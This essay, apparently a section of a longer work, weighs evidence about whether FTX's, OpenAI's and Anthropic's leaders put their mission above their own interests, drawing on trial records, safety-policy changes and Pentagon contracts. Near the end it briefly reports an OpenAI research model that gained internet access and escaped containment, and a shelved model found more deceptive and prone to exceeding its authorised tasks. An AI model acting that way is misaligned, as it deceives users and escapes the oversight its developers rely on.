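| A Corolla and a beanbag | Almost nothing | Who paid for the penthouse? |
| A promise to give away his fortune | Nothing until he gave | How much has he given, and where did the money come from? |
| Fluent talk about ethics | Nothing | Does he keep agreements with colleagues? |
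| Praise from MacAskill | Nothing | What has MacAskill heard against him? |

These signs also weren't independent. Journalists admired the car because of the promise, and believed the promise partly because a well-known philosopher supported it. Someone who multiplied together a likelihood ratio for each sign would have become very confident based on little more than Bankman-Fried's own word.

In 2018, an effective altruist could have made two useful checks without knowing accounting. One was to find out who legally owned Alameda and compare that with what Bankman-Fried had promised his partners. The other was to ask the people who had resigned why they left, preferably one at a time and without Bankman-Fried knowing. Half the company had walked out, which was worth taking seriously because many of them had joined to do good and were giving up their jobs and a share of any future success.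 An early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking against him, so they would probably have said more if promised confidentiality.

Neither check would have revealed the theft of customers' money, which prosecutors date from 2019. To detect it, somebody needed to confirm that FTX held as much as it owed its customers and that Alameda couldn't secretly borrow from it. A donor's beneficiaries can't audit an exchange, but they can ask whether it has a functioning board and a reputable auditor who has also examined the related companies. FTX had no real board. John Ray, who had spent his career cleaning up failed firms, including Enron, before taking over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls".

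## The public claims and private records of OpenAI's founders

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public the private notes, emails and text messages of the company's founders. The trial ran for three weeks in April and May 2026 and ended without a finding on anyone's honesty, unlike the FTX trial, in which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the OpenAI records for themselves.

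### From a nonprofit to an $852 billion company

In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk a plan for a new AI lab, which Field summarises in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. A foundation would own the lab's technology and use it "for the good of the world". Altman also wanted to give researchers shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built, "which should eliminate some of the conflict". He therefore understood the conflict of interest before OpenAI existed. The founders incorporated OpenAI as a nonprofit that December, and its founding document stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

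Musk supplied most of the early money, about $38 million. By 2017 the founders had concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected donors to give. They discussed creating a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors, and it later took billions from Microsoft. In 2025 it turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make money for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. By spring 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion. The nonprofit still exists, and its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

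Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed the charity he funded and enriched themselves. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted the judge to remove both men, undo the conversion and make the for-profit arm pay its nonprofit parent as much as $180 billion, according to Mint.

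### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

In a private journal entry, Brockman asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money to get it.

He has explained the line in two ways. Before the trial, he said under oath that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "definitely mattered" to him, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). In court, he said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. These answers are consistent, and unusually frank for a founder facing a lawsuit about greed.

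Reports give different dates for when Brockman wrote the line. Local News Matters puts it in August 2017, and *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) puts it in September 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018, which can't be right, because Brockman was still deciding whether to accept Musk as leader when he wrote it, and Musk had left six months before that date. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would mean November 2017.

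The date matters because a November entry would look like part of a deception. August or September is more likely, since the founders were then negotiating over Musk's terms. Atkins may have confused the line with a later one. The judge's order of January 2026, available on FindLaw, quotes a note Brockman wrote several days after a meeting with Musk on 6 November. In the note, Brockman set out "our plan" and remarked how nice it would be "to be making the billions". So the more famous line is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but not that he was deceiving Musk when he wrote it.

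Brockman's answers show that he had a selfish motive, as nearly everyone does, so he was not selfless in the strict sense. They don't show whether he was selfless in the ordinary sense, because the 2017 negotiations did not force him to choose between money and the mission. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that they feared giving one man absolute control over AGI. But Brockman also wrote privately that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". A person with either concern alone would have refused Musk.

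In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable". The offer seems to reflect well on Brockman, and carrying it out would have been impressive, but Musk ended the discussions, so the two men gave up nothing.

### The notes of November 2017

By November, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote on 6 November that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they created a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

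Brockman may have been planning to deceive Musk, or reminding himself not to tell Musk something false. Which is more likely depends on what he then said to Musk. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Altman and Brockman assured Musk of their commitment, and that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). But she was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, and at that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the person suing.

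OpenAI replies that the "commitment" was a specific set of terms. Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for a time, and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted, and OpenAI says nobody told him they had. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain another line, in which Brockman predicted that Musk could "correctly" say they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still hoped to start a for-profit company without him. Brockman evidently expected to leave Musk with a false impression, even if he never lied outright.

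In the same notes, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He was objecting to the idea, though critics often treat the phrase "morally bankrupt" as a confession. A man without scruples would be unlikely to record a moral objection where he expected nobody to read it, although Brockman's next remark, that Musk is "really not an idiot", suggests he was also thinking about getting caught.

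OpenAI did create a for-profit arm without Musk sixteen months later, after he had resigned. Altman had sent him the proposed terms in August 2018 and showed him the announcement before publishing it in March 2019. In a 2022 text message, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity at the time and that he hadn't wanted it. If that is true, the founders didn't do quite what Brockman had called morally bankrupt, though they still ended up with the company without Musk.

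### Brockman's promises and private interests

Brockman's unpaid donation is easier to judge than his journal. In 2015 he emailed Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, to ask for money for the new lab, and said he would give $100,000 himself. He never did. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had lied, Brockman disputed the word. He may have meant to pay and forgotten, but he broke a promise he had used to ask someone else for money. He could easily have paid since, as his stake is now worth about 300,000 times that sum.

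Molo also asked why Brockman hadn't given the nonprofit the other $29 billion, since $1 billion had been his goal. Sherwood News reports that Brockman hesitated, then said he had asked Altman how to donate and that Altman would get back to him. Molo's question was a little unfair, because shares in a private company are hard to give away quickly. But Anthropic's founders have at least pledged a specific percentage, and even a revocable pledge is better evidence of an intention to give than a question to Altman.

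Brockman also owned stakes in the chip company Cerebras and the data centre company CoreWeave, both of which made deals with OpenAI. He testified that he took part in the discussions. He believed he had disclosed his stakes to Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member close to Musk, but he offered no proof that he had told Musk.

Brockman's financial tie to Altman is less well known. Mint reports that part of Brockman's early pay was equity from Altman's family office, which manages Altman's private wealth, after OpenAI ran out of Y Combinator shares to give him. This may have been an improvised way to keep a valuable colleague at a nonprofit with little money. But Brockman also sat on the board that was supposed to supervise Altman, so the payment is relevant when he vouches for Altman's character.

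### Altman's missing equity

Altman has often cited his lack of OpenAI shares as evidence of his motives. He told Musk in August 2018 that he probably wouldn't take any, because he was "not doing this for the money anyway" and liked being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want equity if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI. In 2022 he texted Musk, "I personally have no equity and never have".

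This is better evidence against greed than anything in Brockman's record. Brockman's fortune gives some idea of what Altman might have had, although neither could have known in 2018 how much the shares would be worth. Altman's case also shows that a founder could run OpenAI without owning a large part of it. The need to raise billions may explain why OpenAI gave shares to investors and recruits, but not why Brockman had to keep $30 billion worth.

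"Never" was slightly too strong. Altman said in a 2024 interview that he had held small indirect stakes in OpenAI through investment funds. His direct investments in other companies matter more. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had invested in more than 400 companies and his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion. Some of these companies do business with OpenAI. Reddit, in which he was a large shareholder, agreed that year to let OpenAI use its posts. OpenAI disclosed his shareholding and said its independent directors had approved the deal. Helion, a nuclear fusion company he backed, has discussed selling electricity to OpenAI.

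So Altman was not "completely unconflicted". An investor in OpenAI's suppliers can gain when OpenAI overpays them, whereas an ordinary OpenAI shareholder would lose. Disclosure and independent approval reduce this problem for a particular deal, but only if somebody knows about every investment. An outsider can check for such conflicts by comparing Altman's investments with OpenAI's suppliers and partners, and asking who approved each contract.

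Refusing shares also isn't evidence against wanting power. In the September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't understand "why the CEO title is so important to you" and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but didn't answer either question. The two men were in a tense negotiation with him, but they knew him well and weren't trying to win a lawsuit.

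Altman also knew of another possible source of money, Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had recommended the $30 million grant to OpenAI earlier in 2017. According to Zilis's account of a conversation with Altman that month, Karnofsky disliked the move towards a for-profit and might have given more if OpenAI had stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky could not have supplied billions of dollars a year, so this doesn't show that the conversion was unnecessary.

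### Why the board removed Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Several of Altman's critics testified under oath at the trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, said no single event had caused the decision and described a pattern of behaviour concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Mira Murati, then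 the chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

All of these witnesses have interests that could bias their accounts. Toner lost her board seat, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Toner had also worked for Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley, another director who testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Some of Altman's supporters blamed effective altruism for the affair.

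These interests don't explain the evidence very well. Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before he had a rival company, and he risked his position and the value of his OpenAI shares by helping to remove the chief executive. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate his faults at the time. Critics with different interests described similar behaviour. Their accounts aren't fully independent, because Sutskever confided in Toner before the board acted, but together they are still much stronger evidence than one disgruntled colleague's account would be.

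The staff's support for Altman is weaker evidence in his favour than it looks. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his removal threatened it. Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and later said he had wanted to save the company from being destroyed. Other signatories may well have trusted Altman, but they could also have signed for reasons like these.

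WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's removal and that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm dealt with the accusations of lying.

Altman answered mostly with general denials. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo challenged another answer, "I believe so", Altman changed it to yes. Asked whether business associates had called him deceptive, he said he had heard people say that. He claimed not to have seen the testimony of Murati and other former colleagues. A witness under hostile questioning has good reason to say little, so his evasiveness shouldn't count for much against him.

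None of this proves that Altman is selfish, since someone can be dishonest with colleagues for the sake of what he considers a good cause. But it does affect how much weight to give his own statements about his motives. If several people who worked closely with him found that what he said depended on who was listening, then "I'm not doing this for the money" is weak evidence by itself, and weaker than the fact that he did not take a large stake.

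### Applying the same tests to Musk

Musk's early giving is evidence in his favour, since he gave about $38 million to a nonprofit in which he owned no shares. He sought no damages for himself in the lawsuit. When he agreed to help start OpenAI, he wrote that if he really believed AI was the greatest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief".

Musk had publicly pledged $1 billion, however, and gave less than 4% of it. He also used his donations as leverage. In August 2017, during the negotiations over the for-profit company, he told his money manager to keep withholding a $5 million quarterly payment. The next month he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Musk had been discussing his own majority stake in the for-profit company, and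 the money he withheld was a charity's budget, so his case differs from that of a donor who reasonably refuses to subsidise a private company.

Musk's record on control looks worse than Altman's or Brockman's. One proposal for the new company gave him 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each. He wanted to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he promised that this would change quickly. OpenAI says he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he suggested that it might pass to his children. These last two claims come from his opponents. But Brockman and Sutskever had warned him by email, years before any lawsuit, that his terms would let him become the dictator he said he feared.

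Musk then argued for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. When he left in 2018, he told Zilis that he would try to recruit three or four OpenAI staff to Tesla. He feared that Google DeepMind would win the race to AGI, and someone who sincerely believed this might want a single strong rival under firm leadership. But that fear doesn't by itself explain why every version of the plan put him in charge.

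Musk founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. In February 2025, xAI and other investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). A victory in court would have badly hurt xAI's rival, which gave Musk an incentive to sue but doesn't show that his complaint was false. His own expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that the huge financial reward for reaching AGI first could make safety a secondary concern. Under cross-examination, Russell agreed that this would apply to Musk too if Tesla was developing AGI. Musk had announced in March that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI.

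Two days before the trial, Musk messaged Brockman about a settlement, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. According to OpenAI's lawyers, Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". Newsday (2026) notes that the filing describes the exchange but doesn't include the messages. The judge kept the exchange from the jury because OpenAI should have raised it while Musk was testifying. If the account is accurate, Musk wanted to humiliate the two men, but he could also have sincerely believed that they had looted a charity.

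His objection to profit is harder to believe. He wrote in December 2016 that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", and in September 2017 he was arranging a for-profit company for it. The record fits much better with an objection to other people running a for-profit OpenAI than with an objection to any for-profit OpenAI.

### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, because any harm to him had happened before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. The finding was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

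Nobody ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer described the suit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk wrote that the only question was when the two men had stolen the charity, but the verdict supports neither claim. In March 2025 the judge had called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Even a ruling for Musk would not have established the founders' motives, because people can break a legal duty for selfish or unselfish reasons.

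Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Headlines about an appeal that summer can be misleading. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal by xAI in a separate trade secrets case, and reports only Musk's promise to appeal in the charity case.

### How to weigh private records

People usually trust a private note more than a public statement, with good reason, since its writer had no audience to impress. But the public rarely sees the whole note, because each side in a lawsuit picks the lines that help it.

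Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the longer notes that OpenAI published, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was both essentially philanthropic and a for-profit corporation. The missing words reverse much of the meaning. OpenAI, also a litigant, left a passage out of its own extract from Brockman's journal. Readers should look for the longest version available, preferably one that both sides have quoted from, and check what comes before and after the quoted line.

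A diary also records temptations that the writer never acts on. Suppose that 50% of selfless founders who kept a frank journal for years would write a line like Brockman's about $1 billion, as would 80% of other founders. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, which lowers a 50% chance that he is selfless to 38%. These numbers are invented, but a single greedy sentence among hundreds of pages should shift our opinion only moderately. The writer's later actions are usually better evidence. Brockman worried about misleading Musk and then, on the judge's reading, assured him anyway. He also kept $30 billion, which is 30 times the amount he had wanted.

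Private records make the people who keep them look worse than people who don't. We know more about Brockman's wish for money than about Altman's largely because Brockman wrote his down. No comparable trial has made public the journals and messages of Anthropic's founders from the months when they left OpenAI and divided up the shares of their new company. Their public statements may sound purer than Brockman's notes, as Brockman's own public statements did.

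## Choices that set the mission against the leader's interests

Brockman's journal shows what he wanted in 2017, but not what he would have given up for OpenAI's mission. An outsider can learn that about a leader by looking at what the leader chose when the mission conflicted with their own interests, which is the conflict test that follows from the earlier formula.

### How to run a conflict test

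An outsider can start by answering five questions about a decision:

1. What did the leader stand to lose, judging by what he or she knew at the time? A loss that never came still counts if the leader had good reason to expect it.
2. Who would bear the cost? A chief executive who turns down a contract gives up mostly other shareholders' money.
3. Could the leader undo the choice? Delaying a product for two weeks is a smaller sacrifice than cancelling it.
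4. Was the choice public? A person who expects applause needs less concern for others to make it.
5. What would a selfish person have done in the same position? This is often less obvious than it seems, because good behaviour can be good business.

The choice of which decisions to list matters just as much. If a leader has faced twenty such conflicts and put the mission first in ten, an admirer and a critic can each publish ten true examples and reach opposite conclusions. It is better to set a rule for what to include, such as "every safety promise the company has published", before looking up what happened. Even that list will be skewed, because companies publicise their sacrifices, journalists look for betrayals, and outsiders may never hear of a product that a leader quietly dropped.

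### GiveWell's false names

A small case from 2007 shows why the failures should be included. GiveWell was new and had almost no audience, and its founders, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, promoted it on blogs and forums without saying who they were. On the forum MetaFilter, Karnofsky used one account to ask how to find a good charity and another to recommend GiveWell. Other users soon worked out what he had done. GiveWell's board removed him as executive director and fined each founder $5,000. GiveWell still describes the episode on its public list of mistakes and calls the conduct wrong.

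The deception could have brought GiveWell more donors and its founders more standing, so they didn't have to choose between status and the mission as they probably saw it. It is weak evidence of selfishness, because a founder might have done it out of vanity or because he thought more readers would mean more lives saved. It is better evidence that the two men were willing to mislead strangers to advance their cause of providing honest information about charities.

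Publishing an account of the episode counts only slightly in their favour, because MetaFilter's users had already exposed it. Keeping that account online for nearly two decades, when most people would have forgotten the episode, is probably more revealing than the original apology.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had supplied its AI model, Claude, to the US military for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. Its contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It threatened to drop Anthropic, to use a wartime production law to force it to comply, and to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies tied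 to foreign adversaries. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) listed these threats in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and still refused the demand.

His objections were narrower than many admirers assume. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help improve it. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

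The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. But in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the company's finance chief estimated that the label could cut 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the commercial chief reported worried inquiries from more than 100 business customers. One financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract.

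Those executives were asking a court to lift the label, so they had a reason to describe the worst possible harm, which didn't happen. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that revenue between April and June was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, but Amodei couldn't have known that in February. Each founder's stake was then worth nearly $7 billion, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost each of them about $675 million on paper, though they had promised four-fifths of that to charity. Other shareholders would have borne most of the loss.

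The refusal also brought fame. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store that weekend, and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year. Some of this was due to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which had already lifted the app from 42nd place into the top ten. Amodei could have expected praise from his staff and from people who worry about AI, and certainly the president's anger, but he could hardly have counted on a surge of customers.

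Amodei's choice was a fairly good test of whether he put the mission above money, but not of whether he put it above status. A selfish chief executive would probably have accepted the terms with some face-saving language, but a shrewd one might have refused, because Anthropic's reputation as the careful AI company helps it recruit staff and win customers. Suppose that 75% of selfless leaders in Amodei's position would have refused, and 30% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which raises a 50% chance that he is selfless in the ordinary sense to about 71%. These percentages are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would make the refusal worthless or conclusive as evidence.

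A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered the military Claude at nominal cost while it found a replacement. But he kept both exclusions, and Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in November.

Critics can reply that the refusal didn't set the mission against an interest in power, because a company exercises power when it restricts an army's lawful use of its product. Amodei answers that Anthropic never tried to direct military operations and that the department was free to choose another supplier.

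The courts have not settled his motives. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government couldn't punish Anthropic for criticising its views, according to Fortune (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate version of the label by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the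 case.

### The deal OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, although Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's position. OpenAI gives a respectable defence in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It ruled out the same two uses as Anthropic and added a third, high-stakes automated decisions. It would run the models on its own cloud, where its engineers could watch for misuse. It also told the government that Anthropic didn't deserve the label, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

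The contract was looser than that summary suggests. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the AI from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The first version also didn't expressly forbid surveillance using purchased data, which was the example Amodei had given. OpenAI added that ban on 2 March. Altman himself described the original deal as "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

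Signing the deal brought OpenAI revenue and the government's favour. If its technical safeguards work as well as it claims, signing also served the mission. OpenAI's only self-interested reason not to sign was the risk to its reputation, and many users did cancel their subscriptions. A greedy leader would have signed, but so might a sincere one who wanted the military to have a careful supplier. The deal should slightly lower a fair observer's opinion of Altman's motives, mainly because of its timing. His quick correction is only weak evidence in his favour, since he made it under heavy public pressure.

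### Anthropic's promises about its own models

The Pentagon dispute tested whether Anthropic would give up a customer. Scharpf discusses the refusal alongside the warnings of existential risk in the company's prospectus. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Deciding whether to hold back the technology itself is a harder test for someone who believes this.

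Anthropic put its mission ahead of its leaders' interests once, early on. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Nobody knew then how large the market would be, so Anthropic gave up more than it knew, but the decision still counts in its favour.

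Critics say that Anthropic's leaders also promised privately not to push forward the frontier of AI, and broke the promise in March 2024 by releasing Claude 3, which the company said outperformed OpenAI's best model. The closest that *Core Views* comes to such a promise is a remark that the company avoided publishing some research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Without a record of what anybody promised, an outsider should list this case as unresolved. A critic in the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees distinguished any such vague promises from the company's scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that the critic should hold them to.

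That policy, which dates from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic kept much of its safety commitment. In May 2025 it activated filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, although its tests had not shown for certain that its models were dangerous enough to need them. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) also admits to small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. Its decision to narrow the security standard that accompanied the filters deserves more suspicion. The change, made the same month, meant that Anthropic no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated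 insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may only have corrected an unrealistic draft, but the company should expect questions about loosening a standard just as it had to meet it.

On 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause, though it may still choose to. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had lost interest in AI safety, and no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since the think tank RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable states. Anthropic pointed out that it could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet. Instead, it replaced the promise with regular reports on risk and public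 goals on which it grades itself.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky, who was not at the company when it made the commitments, had argued for easing the restrictions. He had earlier told the podcaster Rob Wiblin, speaking only for himself, that he would stop if an AI was powerful enough to do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he said, he would ask what a pause could achieve, because it might shock governments into acting, or everyone might laugh at the people warning of doom and carry on.

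thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. People had taken jobs and defended the company in public on the strength of it. The strongest point on the critics' side is that the promise disappeared before it could cost Anthropic very much. The company's best defence is that it announced the change openly and argued for it, when it could have fudged its test results.

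The founders might have lost most of their fortunes and their place at the front of the field in a pause, so both money and status favoured dropping the promise. Whether the mission also favoured dropping it depends on whether a pause by one company helps. If 90% of self-interested leaders would have dropped it, and 60% of selfless leaders who had come to think a lone pause useless, the likelihood ratio of selfless to self-interested is about 0.67. An observer who was 71% confident that the leaders were selfless after the Pentagon refusal would fall back to about 63%. The rewrite of the policy should lower confidence in Anthropic's future promises more, whatever its motives. By July the company had revised the policy four more times, the last being Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

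Leaders who think stopping alone is useless should welcome a law that stops their rivals too. California nearly passed a modest one, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model write and follow a safety plan, and would have let the state sue them. In July Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted to remove a proposed new regulator and the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had happened. Legislators accepted several of its requests, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

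Anthropic's supporters note that it was more favourable to the bill than OpenAI was. Its critics reply that Anthropic helped weaken the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support when it needed more. Both are right, and the episode counts only slightly in Amodei's favour. The bill would have imposed costs on Anthropic, but smaller ones than on a rival with no safety plan. By the same test, Musk deserves at least as much credit, since he called for the bill to pass even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, but that law mainly requires companies to publish the kind of safety plan Anthropic already published, so it required little new from Anthropic.

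### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company halted training and testing of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains them with no live internet connection.

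At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably an AI does what its developers intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

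These decisions cost OpenAI real money, because it kept expensive computers from their main use and went without a new flagship model in the weeks before Anthropic's listing. They also show that a leading AI company can stop for a while without its rivals stopping too, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes this impossible. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI could make up much of the lost time. It didn't have to give up its lead permanently, as a company might under the commitment that Anthropic dropped.

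A selfish company might well have taken the same steps. After one model had escaped containment, a second and worse escape could have brought lawsuits and strict regulation, and customers don't want an AI agent that deceives them. If 80% of companies led by selfless people would have taken these steps, and 55% of other companies, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5. These steps are better evidence about OpenAI as an organisation than about Altman or Brockman, because outsiders don't know what either man argued for.

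### The three dismissed researchers

On 9 October, eight days after the second pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety and said they feared the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

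If the researchers are right, OpenAI's leaders chose to control embarrassing information rather than allow outside scrutiny. That would be strong evidence against them, because scrutiny is the main thing an evaluator like METR offers. If OpenAI is right, its leaders' choice didn't conflict with the mission, since a company that can't protect sensitive information can't keep dangerous technology safe either. Both sides have an interest in their own version being believed, and no court or independent investigator has decided between them.

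For now, the dismissals should change an observer's view very little. Three things could change that: the messages to METR, the exact rule that OpenAI says the researchers broke, and how it treated other employees who broke that rule without having raised safety concerns. OpenAI could let an outsider examine all three in confidence, and refusing would count somewhat against it.

The researchers' own motives are also hard to judge from this. They lost well-paid jobs, but this was a deliberate sacrifice only if they knew, when they wrote to METR, that they might be fired.

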